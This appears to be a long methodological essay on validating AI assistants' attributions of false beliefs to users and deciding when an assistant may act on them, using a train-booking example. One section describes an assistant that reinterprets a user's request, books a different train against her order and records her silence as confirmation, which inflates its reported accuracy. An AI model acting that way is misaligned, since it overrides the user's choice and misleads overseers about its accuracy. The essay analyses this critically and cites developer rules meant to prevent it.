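Each of these checks measures something other than what the target believed, and each has its own sources of error. An assessor can therefore combine checks whose errors have different causes. If a system's attributions match travellers' answers, their remarks while booking and the taxis they order, a single fault is unlikely to explain all three matches. The assessor has to plan the combination before collecting any data.

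### The claim and the criteria

A study should begin by stating the claim it will test, such as "When this assistant attributes a false belief about an arrival time to an adult who has just asked for a train, it is right at least 80 percent of the time." This specifies the people, the kind of belief, the moment and the passing score. It does not cover whether the belief led to the request, which would need a separate experiment.

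*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviews software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. It explains that experts' markings on an X-ray are an adequate criterion for the claim that software finds what experts see on that X-ray, but not for the claim that it detects the disease. The review distinguishes three properties of a criterion: whether people set it without using the system's data, how close it comes to the truth, and whether it labels the thing the claim is about. Observers who read the same one-line request as the assistant don't meet the first condition, because they are using the system's data. A traveller's answer to "Did you hear about the timetable change?" meets that condition but may not label the right thing, since the claim is about the arrival time.

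| Criterion | What it measures | Main error | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers' judgments | What other people conclude | Observers share a mistake | The system reads people as other people do |
| Later actions | What the target did next | Another belief or desire explains the action | The system predicts actions that depend on the belief |
| Task success | Whether help based on the attribution worked | The help works whatever the target believed | The system helps |
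| Elicited belief | What the target says when asked | The question creates or changes the belief | The system matches what people say they believe |
| Think-aloud protocol | What the target says while acting | People leave out what they take for granted | The system finds beliefs that people voice |
| Information manipulation | What researchers told the target | The target didn't take it in or believe it | The system can tell misinformed people from informed ones |
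| Labels on users' questions | What annotators think a question assumes | The asker didn't believe it | The system finds false assumptions in questions |
| Simulated agents | The belief a designer gave a program | People don't behave like the program | The method works when its assumptions hold |

The assessor should choose at least two criteria that are likely to go wrong for different reasons. Human observers and a language model that read the same text make a poor pair, because a fact missing from the text will mislead both. A direct question and a taxi order make a better pair, because the question may prompt a doubt, while the taxi may be for somebody else. But if the question makes a traveller doubt the old time, they may also order a later taxi, so the assessor needs a comparison group that orders taxis without being questioned.

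### The order of events and the scoring plan

For each request in the sample, the study should run in this order:

1. The system records its attribution and its confidence where neither the user nor the coders can see them.
2. The user answers the assessor's questions.
3. The assistant replies, and software records what the user does next.
4. Coders label the answers and actions without seeing the attribution.
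5. The assessor compares the labels with the attributions.

If the user saw the attribution before answering, she might simply adopt it, and the system would appear to have been right.

Before the study begins, the assessor should write down how precisely an attribution has to match the belief, what level of confidence counts as belief, which participants to exclude, and what the main measure and passing score are. Otherwise the assessor could easily choose a rule that favors the system after seeing the results. If a worthless system has a 5 percent chance of passing under each of ten independent scoring rules, it has about a 40 percent chance of passing under at least one.

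The plan should also list the types of belief to report separately. A system that detects 117 of 130 false beliefs has a detection rate of 90 percent, but it might have found all 100 mistakes about old timetables and only 17 of 30 (57 percent) about ticket conditions. It helps to divide cases by how the mistake arose as well as by subject, since a mistake that comes from habit leaves different evidence from one that comes from a misread email.

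### Base rates

Suppose that 130 of 1,000 requests rest on a false belief, and that a detector catches 90 percent of those 130 and wrongly flags 20 percent of the other 870. The 13 percent rate is an estimate of how many questions to assistants contain a false presupposition, which isn't a measured base rate for false beliefs. The table compares the detector's results on these requests and on a test set in which half the requests rest on a false belief.

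| | 1,000 real requests | Test set, half false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Requests resting on a false belief | 130 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 117 | 450 |
| Other requests | 870 | 500 |
| Wrongly flagged | 174 | 100 |
| All attributions | 291 | 550 |
| Attributions that are right | 40% | 82% |
| Overall accuracy | 81% | 85% |
| Accuracy of a system that never flags anyone | 87% | 50% |

The share of attributions that are right is the positive predictive value. If π is the base rate, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, it equals

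*s*π / (*s*π + *f*(1 − π))

Both columns describe the same detector. On real requests, when it says that a user is mistaken, it is wrong more often than right, because its false alarms come from the much larger group of users who are not mistaken. For 80 percent of these judgments to be correct at this base rate, without missing more false beliefs, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20 percent to about 3.4 percent.

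A balanced test set is still an efficient way to estimate *s* and *f*, because it contains many false beliefs. *Binary diagnostic tests*, a statistics course text, calls the medical version a case-control design, in which researchers fix the numbers of sick and healthy people they test. But the assessor has to combine the two rates with a base rate from real users, and the rates may change outside the test set if its cases were unusually clear.

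### When the criterion is wrong

So far we have assumed that the assessor knows who holds the false belief. Now suppose the assessor has only a criterion that detects 80 percent of the false beliefs and wrongly reports a false belief in 10 percent of the other cases. Using it, the assessor correctly labels 104 of the 130 mistaken travellers as mistaken and wrongly labels 87 others, for a total of 191.

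The table shows how the same detector would score against this criterion. The detector's errors are independent of the criterion's in the middle column, and the two share as many errors as possible in the last.

| | Scored against the truth | Criterion with independent errors | Criterion with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a false belief | 130 | 191 | 191 |
| Flagged among these | 117 (90%) | 111 (58%) | 191 (100%) |
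| Labelled otherwise | 870 | 809 | 809 |
| Flagged among these | 174 (20%) | 180 (22%) | 100 (12%) |
| Attributions counted as right | 40% | 38% | 66% |

Independent errors make the detector look worse than it is, especially at detecting false beliefs, because nearly half of the 191 "false beliefs" aren't real. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, mention an early case in computing, where researchers who treat a doctor's diagnosis as correct overestimate the errors of a computer's diagnosis. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that shared errors can have the opposite effect. Here the detector is usually wrong when it flags someone, but shared errors make it look usually right.

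Shared errors can also distort a comparison between two systems. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which an imperfect criterion strongly biased the difference between two tests' error rates only when one test shared the criterion's errors and the other didn't. An assessor who uses a language model to code transcripts should expect this problem when comparing an assistant built on the same model with one that isn't.

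If the assessor knows the criterion's error rates, it is possible to correct for them. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives formulas for medical tests. For the base rate, the calculation is

(0.191 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.13

where 0.191 is the share labelled as false beliefs, 0.10 is the criterion's false-alarm rate and 0.80 is its detection rate. To correct the detector's rates when its errors are independent of the criterion's, we solve

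104*s* + 87*f* = 111

26*s* + 783*f* = 180

and recover *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.20. With shared errors, the right-hand sides become 191 and 100, and the solution is a detection rate of 178 percent. That is impossible, so the assessor would know something was wrong. With fewer shared errors, the answer could be wrong and still look reasonable.

Nobody has an error-free measure of belief to calculate the criterion's error rates from, so the assessor should try a range of plausible values. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* recalculated the accuracy of software that reads brain scans for nine combinations of assumed error rates in the radiologists' labels. It also tried 50,000 random combinations and reported how many gave impossible results. If the criterion in our example had a false-alarm rate of 5 percent instead of 10, its 191 labels would imply a base rate of 19 percent instead of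 13.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on what it reads, so a rate measured on one agent's records may not apply to another's. It recommends correcting scores only where the calibration data cover the agent under test, and reporting a range otherwise.

### Comparing methods across several beliefs

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to check whether different methods measure the same thing. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and calculate the correlation between every pair of measurements. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate, and more strongly than measurements of different traits by different methods. Ideally, they should also correlate more strongly than measurements of different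 traits by the same method. The traits should also relate to each other in a similar way whichever method is used.

Measures often fail validation on real data. In one study that Campbell and Fiske re-examined, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty and took a word-association test meant to measure both. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy on the test. The ratings probably reflected mostly how much the children liked each other, or some other general impression, so the 0.74 correlation alone is weak evidence that courteous children are honest.

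For travellers, the traits would be separate beliefs, such as when the train arrives and whether the ticket is refundable. Suppose that people who answer one question wrongly usually answer the other wrongly too, but neither answer matches what they say while booking. The questions may then be measuring carelessness rather than either belief.

Campbell and Fiske also examined ratings of clinical psychologists on 22 traits, made by staff, teammates and the psychologists themselves. Staff and teammates agreed with each other (average correlation 0.43) much more than either agreed with the psychologists' self-ratings (0.25 for staff and 0.21 for teammates). Part of the reason is that the staff could see the teammates' ratings when they made their own, so a validation study should collect each criterion without access to the others. Self-ratings also bunched at the favourable end of the scale.

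If two methods disagree, the matrix doesn't show which one is wrong. Campbell and Fiske add that there may be no single trait for both to measure. One example may be a traveller who gives the new arrival time when asked but keeps acting on the old one.

### Estimating errors without knowing the truth

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Statisticians call this a latent-class method because it treats the truth as a hidden category. It can start from the majority's labels and count how often each observer disagrees with them. It then uses those error rates to recalculate how likely each label is to be correct, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

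For a traveller with labels from three sources, the second step is

Pr(belief | labels) ∝ Pr(belief) × Pr(label₁ | belief) × Pr(label₂ | belief) × Pr(label₃ | belief)

Multiplying the probabilities assumes conditional independence. An error by one source must not make an error by another more likely, either among travellers who really hold the belief or among those who don't.

Hui and Walter showed that two tests can be enough if researchers apply both to two groups with different base rates. Two yes-or-no tests divide each group into four categories, whose shares must add up to 1, so each group provides three independent numbers. The two groups therefore provide six, and there are six unknowns: two base rates and two error rates for each test. The method assumes that a test's error rates are the same in both groups.

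Hui and Walter tried their method on two tuberculosis tests, Mantoux and Tine, using data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7 percent of the school district group and 71.7 percent of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that Mantoux missed 3.4 percent of cases and Tine 3.1 percent. Among 362 patients whose disease a laboratory culture had proved, the tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 percent, which is close and supports the estimates of missed cases. They report no similar check on false positives. The method also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. Hui and Walter say this is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests.

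An information manipulation gives an assessor two suitable groups, because the false belief will be more common among people who received the old timetable. The assessor could then use a direct question and a behavioural measure with both groups.

These methods can fail badly when criteria share a bias. Suppose the same 1,000 travellers always answer correctly about their own beliefs, so the 130 who hold the false belief report it. Two language models read the requests and both flag the same 291 people, including 117 of those 130. A latent-class analysis of the three sets of labels will estimate that the language models never make a mistake, that the base rate is 29 percent, and that travellers' own answers reveal only 40 percent of false beliefs. This solution fits the data perfectly, so a test of fit can't expose the error.

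Language models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 percent. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7 percent on this task, slightly below the 72.0 percent for a simple majority vote.

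A standard formula converts the average correlation between errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39 and were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Better models from different companies aren't necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when the models judged which of two answers was better. All three were over 90 percent accurate, but together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

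Statisticians can add terms for shared errors to a model if they know which tests share them. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does this for two tests that measure the same biological process in sheep and goats. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends choosing these terms beforehand, based on how the tests work. For beliefs, that means listing the sources of error that the criteria share, such as the same missing fact or the same language model.

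Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if errors may depend on each other in any way, a panel's answers alone are compatible with every base rate from 0 to 100 percent. Outside evidence about error rates narrows the range. Suppose we know from other data that our detector catches at least 90 percent of false beliefs and wrongly flags at most 20 percent of other requests. It flagged 29.1 percent of requests, so the base rate can be at most 0.291 / 0.90, or 32 percent, and must be at least (0.291 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 11 percent. This range is wide, but it holds however the errors depend on each other.

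### Confidence, tracking and constant bias

If a system reports confidence levels, the assessor should check its calibration. About 80 percent of the attributions it makes with 80 percent confidence should be right. A system that is well calibrated on a balanced test set can still be far too confident in use. In the base-rate example, 82 percent confidence would be correct for flags on the test set, but only 40 percent of flags on real requests are right.

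The assessor can adjust for this if *s* and *f* stay the same. On the balanced set, the odds that a flag is right are 450 to 100, or 4.5. Multiplying 4.5 by the real odds of a false belief, 130 to 870, gives odds of 0.67, or a probability of 40 percent.

A system can be calibrated without helping anyone tell correct flags from incorrect ones, as when it gives 40 percent for all 291 flags. Another system might give 80 percent for 100 of them, of which 80 are right, and 19 percent for the other 191, of which 37 are right. It is equally well calibrated but much more useful. The average squared error, on which the quadratic payment rule is based, reflects this difference, at 0.24 for the first system and 0.16 for the second.

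Some systems estimate how confident the traveller is, which raises a separate question. Riehm (2026), in *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, describes the truth and bias model, which psychologists use to separate tracking from directional bias. Tracking is how closely judgments rise and fall with the criterion. Directional bias is how far they sit above or below it. A simple version is

estimate − *M* = *d* + *t* × (report − *M*)

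where *M* is the average confidence that travellers report, *d* is the directional bias at that average and *t* is the tracking.

Suppose three travellers say they are 10, 30 and 50 percent confident that the train arrives before eleven, and the system estimates 40, 50 and 60. The correlation is perfect, but *d* is 20 and *t* is only 0.5. The bias varies with the traveller's confidence, since the system is 30 points too high for the first traveller and 10 for the last. Because the errors are regular, a simple adjustment would fix them all. If *t* were zero, no adjustment would help, because the estimates would carry no information about differences between travellers.

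### People with no settled belief

The answer key needs labels for people who hold the false belief, people who hold the true one, and people who have no belief on the question. It also needs an "undetermined" label for people whose answers change when the assessor repeats the question, or whose answers conflict with their actions, such as someone who says the bridge is closed but drives towards it. The assessor should count these people separately and let the system answer "undetermined" too. The report should state how often the system gave that answer, because otherwise a system could improve its score by declining to judge every difficult case.

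A target who didn't answer is different, because she may have a settled belief that the assessor doesn't know. Riehm's coding scheme sensibly leaves a case unclassified if there is nothing to score, and never treats an unscorable item as a low score. An assessor can do the same and then report the range that the missing cases allow. Suppose 30 of the 291 flagged travellers gave no usable answer and the system was right about 110 of the other 261. Its positive predictive value is 42 percent among those who answered, but could be from 38 to 48 percent among all 291.

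### How many requests to collect

The precision of the detection rate depends on the number of false beliefs in the sample. With 130 false beliefs and a detection rate of 90 percent, the margin of error is about five percentage points. Reducing it to three would take about 384 false beliefs, or nearly 3,000 random requests at a base rate of 13 percent. To report a separate rate for each of four equally common types of belief with the same precision, the assessor would need almost 12,000 requests.

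Questioning everyone the system flags and only a random sample of the rest takes less work than questioning everyone, but a small sample leaves the detection rate uncertain. Suppose the assessor questions 100 of the 709 unflagged travellers and finds two who hold the false belief. The estimate for all 709 is about 14 missed cases, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 50. With 117 correct flags, the detection rate could be anywhere from 70 to 98 percent.

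Adding judges doesn't replace adding people, because nine labels on each of 1,000 requests are not 9,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 comparisons and tested whether one group of answers was significantly better than another. On one part of their data, the difference was significant in 79 percent of the sets when they counted every vote separately, but in 52 percent when they counted each comparison once.

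### Checklist for a published claim of validation

- Does the claim name the belief, the people and the setting, and does the criterion measure that belief?
- Did anyone obtain evidence from the targets themselves, or does "ground truth" mean the opinion of observers or a language model?
- Did the targets answer before they saw the system's output, and did the coders work without seeing it?
- Could the system and the criterion make the same mistakes, for example because they use the same text or the same model?
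- Did the test include people with true beliefs, and people with no belief on the question?
- What was the base rate in the test, and what is the positive predictive value at the base rate among real users?
- How did the system compare with one that never attributes a false belief?
- Did the researchers fix the scoring rules and exclusions beforehand?
- Do they report results for each type of belief, with the number of false beliefs and a margin of error?
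- How many targets did they drop or label as undetermined, and how much could those cases change the result?
- If they corrected for errors in the criterion, where did the error rates come from, and does the result survive other plausible values?
- If they claim that the belief caused the action, did they correct the belief for a random half of the people and compare what the two halves did?

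## Deciding when an assistant may act on an attribution

When the traveller asks for the 9:10, an assistant that books trains has to respond before anyone has checked whether she has the arrival time wrong. It can book the train and say nothing, book it and tell her the new arrival time, ask whether she still wants it, or book a different train.

If an assistant books a different train against a user's will, for her own good, that is paternalism. People usually object to paternalism, but much less when the person is making a mistake, so wrongly attributing a false belief to her can make interference look like help.

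### Mill's bridge

We normally respect other people's choices, including bad ones, because we presume that they understand what they are choosing. When we judge that someone is mistaken about what she is choosing, we drop that presumption. The philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is damaged. If there is no time to warn him, Mill argued, a passer-by can seize him and turn him back without infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

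Philosophers call this soft paternalism. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines a soft paternalist as someone who thinks interference is justifiable only if the person did not choose in a substantially voluntary way. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop even a man who knew the bridge was dangerous. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example, the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist may hold him back until she finds out whether he knows about it. If he does, she has to let him cross.

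Her justification therefore depends on an attribution. Suppose the man is an engineer who has come to inspect the damage. The passer-by who grabs him has the same good intentions and evidence as before, but she is now obstructing an informed choice, which a soft paternalist can't defend.

Mill's passer-by also has no chance to give a warning. An assistant is usually already messaging the traveller and can tell her the new arrival time in one sentence. Mill's bridge example therefore supports telling or asking her more strongly than it supports booking another train.

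"Soft" has a second meaning that could confuse readers of product documents. *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalist* quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls paternalism soft when it preserves freedom of choice. An assistant that books the 8:10 and offers a button to switch back would be soft in Sunstein's sense even if the traveller had known all the relevant facts. Under Arneson's definition, it would be soft only if she had been mistaken.

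### How a wrong attribution gets recorded as a success

An assistant can move from a suspicion to an apparent confirmation in four steps.

1. It infers that the traveller believes the old timetable.
2. It reinterprets her request. She wrote "the 9:10", but it now treats this as a request for a train that arrives before eleven.
3. It books the 8:10.
4. She doesn't object, and the software records the attribution as correct.

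The second step is the easiest to overlook. Once the assistant has reinterpreted the request, booking the 8:10 counts as following her instructions, so requiring it to follow them won't prevent the substitution.

Her silence in the fourth step is poor evidence that the assistant was right. She may not have opened the confirmation, or she may have decided that complaining was too much trouble. Suppose the assistant overrides 100 travellers and is right about 80 of them. If a quarter of the other 20 complain, a developer who counts silence as confirmation will report an accuracy of 95 percent. If the assistant is right about only 60, ten people will complain at the same rate, and the reported accuracy will still be 90 percent. A developer who then trains the system on these records will teach it to repeat some of its mistakes.

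The substitution also prevents the traveller from doing things that would have shown what she believed. With a ticket for the 9:10, she might have ordered a taxi for 10:50 or warned the organiser that she would be late, but she has no reason to do either with a ticket for the 8:10. More logs won't help distinguish a correct attribution from an incorrect one, because both can leave the same record of a request, a substitution and no complaint.

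A developer could get better evidence by having the assistant ask in a random share of the cases where it would otherwise override. The log should also keep the traveller's exact words, because if it records only that she requested a train arriving before eleven, nobody can later check whether that was what she requested.

### When a disobedient robot does worse

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses mathematically when a robot should depart from its orders. In the model, a human knows what she wants but sometimes gives a poor order by chance. The robot has to use her orders to learn what she wants. It describes each possible action by features, such as a train's price and arrival time, estimates how much weight she gives to each feature, and picks the action that scores best under those weights.

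The researchers define the robot's autonomy advantage as the average value it gains by using its own judgment:

Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so it can never do better than the person giving the orders. Milli and colleagues give a serious argument against such blind obedience. They prove that if a robot's model is correct and the robot makes the best use of the orders it has heard, Δ is never negative, and it is positive if the person's orders are sometimes wrong.

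The result changes when the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations with missing features, Δ could fall below zero, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that simply obeyed. These robots also disobeyed more often than they should have. Robots whose models included irrelevant features erred in the safer direction by obeying more than a robot with the correct model would have, and they still did better than a blindly obedient one.

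Suppose a robot compares trains by price and arrival time, and has learned from past bookings that the traveller likes to be punctual. When she orders the 9:10 to sit with her colleague, the robot may treat the order as a mistake because its model has no feature for the colleague. In an extreme case, the 9:10 is exactly halfway between the 8:10 and the 10:10 in both price and arrival time. Whatever weights the robot uses, one of the other two trains scores at least as well, so it has no reason to book the 9:10 however often she orders it.

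Milli and colleagues also found a way for one kind of robot to detect missing features. This robot uses the weights that make the human's orders most probable. If it considers a single order by itself, it can nearly always find weights that make that order the best choice, so it should obey. The researchers had the robot obey its first ten orders while checking whether it would have chosen to obey each one considered by itself. If it would have rejected more than a few, it concluded that its model was incomplete and kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

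These results come from proofs and simulations in which the human's errors are random slips. A false belief, however, can produce the same wrong order every week, and a robot that treats orders as noisy evidence of what she wants might conclude that she likes arriving at 11:20. The check for missing features was not designed to find errors about what she knows. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience.

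### Complying, informing, asking and overriding

The assistant's best response depends on how likely it is to be right and how bad each mistake would be. The table compares the four responses using invented penalties. If the traveller is mistaken and would have preferred the 8:10, the penalty for arriving late is 20. The penalty for taking her off a train she really wanted is 10. Answering a question before the booking adds 1. Reading a note that comes with the booking adds 0.2, and changing the ticket afterwards adds another 3.

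| Chance that she is mistaken and would prefer the 8:10 | Comply: book the 9:10 and say nothing | Inform: book it and tell her the new time | Ask before booking | Override: book the 8:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 9.90 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 9.50 |
| 40% | 8.00 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 80% | 16.00 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 95% | 19.00 | 3.05 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Each figure is the average loss, so lower is better. With these costs, informing is best up to about 27 percent, apart from very small probabilities, and asking is best from there to 90 percent. If *p* is the probability in the first column, overriding beats asking only when

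(1 − *p*) × (loss from a wrong override) < cost of asking

With a loss of 10 and a cost of 1, *p* has to be above 90 percent.

That threshold is hard to reach because *p* is the probability that three things are all true: she holds the false belief, the belief led to her request, and the assistant knows what she would choose instead. She might, for example, prefer to join the meeting by phone. If the assistant is 95 percent sure of each of these, given the ones before it, *p* is only 86 percent and it should still ask. The detector in the base-rate example was right about the belief in only 40 percent of the cases it flagged, so an assistant relying on it would have to ask much more often than it overrode a request.

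Another advantage of informing and asking is that neither requires the assistant to say anything about the traveller's mind. The assistant can check "The 9:10 now arrives at 11:20" against the timetable, and the sentence is true whether she believed the old timetable, had never thought about the arrival time, or already knew the new one. "You seem to think the old timetable still applies" adds a claim about her beliefs, which the assistant can't check and which may irritate her if it is false.

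The losses vary with the situation. If the traveller could undo a wrong substitution, reducing the loss from 10 to 2, overriding would be better than asking once *p* passed 50 percent. But she can undo it only if she notices in time. If she does so only half the time, the average loss is 6 and the threshold is 83 percent.

Asking can also become more burdensome or less useful with repetition. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions may start confirming everything out of habit. A traveller who has answered the same question about the 9:10 for six weeks may approve it in the seventh without reading it. The assistant could remember her answer, as long as it asks again when something relevant changes.

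Sometimes an assistant can't ask before it acts. A player in the landing game can't answer questions while the spacecraft is falling, so Reddy and colleagues' assistant overrode her key presses. Her intended landing site was already known, and a mistake would lose her only one round. Players felt more in control with the assistant than without it, so overriding people can work well for them when their goal is certain.

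The formula has a moral gap too. Arneson distinguishes two arguments against paternalism. One is practical, that permitting it does more harm than good in the long run. The other is that people have a right to autonomy, which paternalism violates even when its results are good. The formula counts a loss only when the attribution is wrong, so it leaves out the second argument. We could add a cost *k* for making the decision without her, which applies even when the assistant is right:

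(1 − *p*) × 10 + *k* < 1

If *k* is 0.5, the assistant needs to be more than 95 percent sure. If *k* is 1 or more, no level of confidence is enough, and it should always ask when it can.

### Errors that an assistant leaves standing

An assistant that is too reluctant to conclude that people are mistaken may let them come to harm. In the table, complying silently is best only when the chance that the person is mistaken is below about 1.2 percent, and at 40 percent it is worse than overriding. This danger exists in medicine, where models often answered patients' questions with advice that clinicians had avoided because the questions rested on false assumptions.

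A more basic weakness is that language models can fail to acknowledge a false belief the user has just stated. To test for this, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, built KaBLE from 500 true sentences in ten subjects and 500 false versions of them. For example, they changed "QR codes were invented in Japan in 1994" to place the invention in the UK. In one task, the user says "I believe that" followed by one of the sentences, then asks "Do I believe that?" about the same sentence, so the correct answer is always yes.

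Fifteen models were asked whether a user believed something he had said he believed. They answered correctly 92.1 percent of the time when the belief was true, but only 54.4 percent of the time when it was false. When the false belief was somebody else's, they scored 80.7 percent. In one case, a user said he believed "octothorpe" was another name for the % sign and asked whether he believed it. GPT-4o answered no, because the word refers to the # sign.

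*Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, a Stanford University interview with James Zou, one of the study's leaders, reports that the researchers later tested 24 models. Zou says that even newer models designed for reasoning had trouble separating beliefs from facts. If a user says he believes that people use only 10 percent of their brains and then asks what fraction he believes they use, ChatGPT tends to explain that this is a myth instead of telling him what he believes.

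In that example, the model does correct the dangerous belief, but it checks the fact when the user has asked about the person. The questions are also artificial, since people rarely ask whether they believe what they have just said, and a model could take the question as a request to check the fact. But questions about a third person's belief are just as odd, so this can't easily explain why models did better on them. Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so the scores don't show how well current assistants perform.

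The distinction still matters when a correction has to go beyond one fact. If the traveller says "I believe the 9:10 gets in at 10:50", an assistant can give her the new time without registering what she believed. But she may have arranged a taxi and a coffee based on the old time, and the assistant can help with those only if it keeps track of her belief as well as the timetable. Zou thinks advice should take account of what the individual believes, but warns that a model that builds a picture of its user may rely on stereotypes and misjudge what that person needs.

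### What developers' rules say

In the early-2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI asked them to correct users' mistaken statements politely, according to 24 Канал's *ChatGPT станет другим*. The October 2025 version also covers mistaken requests. If a user may have made a mistake in a message, such as leaving out "not", the assistant should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences. It may push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect her final decision. It must also stay within the scope she has agreed to, even when going beyond it seems to be in her best interest. Under these rules, the assistant should ask about the 9:10 and book it if she still wants it.

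Two other passages in the same document make the outcome less certain. In one, OpenAI includes instructions "suspected to be mistaken" among those that don't apply, and says that models should typically ignore such instructions. The passage refers to the section about asking for confirmation, but a model that learned only the first part could take it as permission to override the user's instruction. In the other, OpenAI tells models to avoid needless questions by assuming that users have roughly the goals of an average, reasonable person. Because the average person wants to be on time for a meeting, that assumption makes the traveller look more mistaken, and it discourages the question that would lead the traveller to mention the colleague.

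OpenAI has since revised the document, and it published a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a new passage warning that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model can point out things the user may have overlooked, such as that she might regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". Under this rule, the assistant may not turn "the 9:10" into "a train that arrives before eleven".

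OpenAI gives several examples of how to do this in practice:

- A user asks for chicken pad Thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order. It shouldn't ignore the allergy, and it shouldn't tell the restaurant about it without asking.
- A user who once asked the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should check once, then order it if she confirms. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* adds that it should not ask at all about cupcakes for her child's class.
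- A user wants help comparing job offers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model may use priorities that she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets her correct them.

The last example would also make mistakes easier to find, because a user can't correct an assumption she doesn't know about. But thezvi complains that several considerations already settle many of the new examples, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. The pad Thai order supports this complaint, since a severe allergy makes one short question worthwhile on almost any view. A traveller whom the assistant has asked about the same train for six weeks is a harder case. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the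 new rules.

According to thezvi, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI sets out rules of action. Anthropic's approach probably leaves more to the model's judgment of the particular user, so it is more important to know how good that judgment is.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. It had not yet trained any models on the code, and planned to revise it after six weeks of consultation and use it to guide development from 2027 (Help Net Security, *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models*, 2026). The draft limits overriding by barring models from extending a task beyond what the user or operator has authorised, and from making it harder for a person to redirect or cancel it (Expansión, *Microsoft pone límite a sus futuros modelos de IA*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads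 Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the company still wanted the public's views on whether AI should respect a user's boundaries and how it should treat someone in a sensitive state (*Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*).

Microsoft also plans to test whether its models follow the code. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes one scenario in which a model should refuse to make a high-stakes personal decision for a user, and another in which it should stop a file transfer without undoing completed steps on its own initiative. By the same reasoning, an assistant that discovers it has wrongly booked the 8:10 should tell the traveller and let her decide what to do. One of Microsoft's models generated the sample conversations, so the users are invented. Tests like these can show whether a model leaves a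 decision to the user, but not how often it would be right about what a real user believes.
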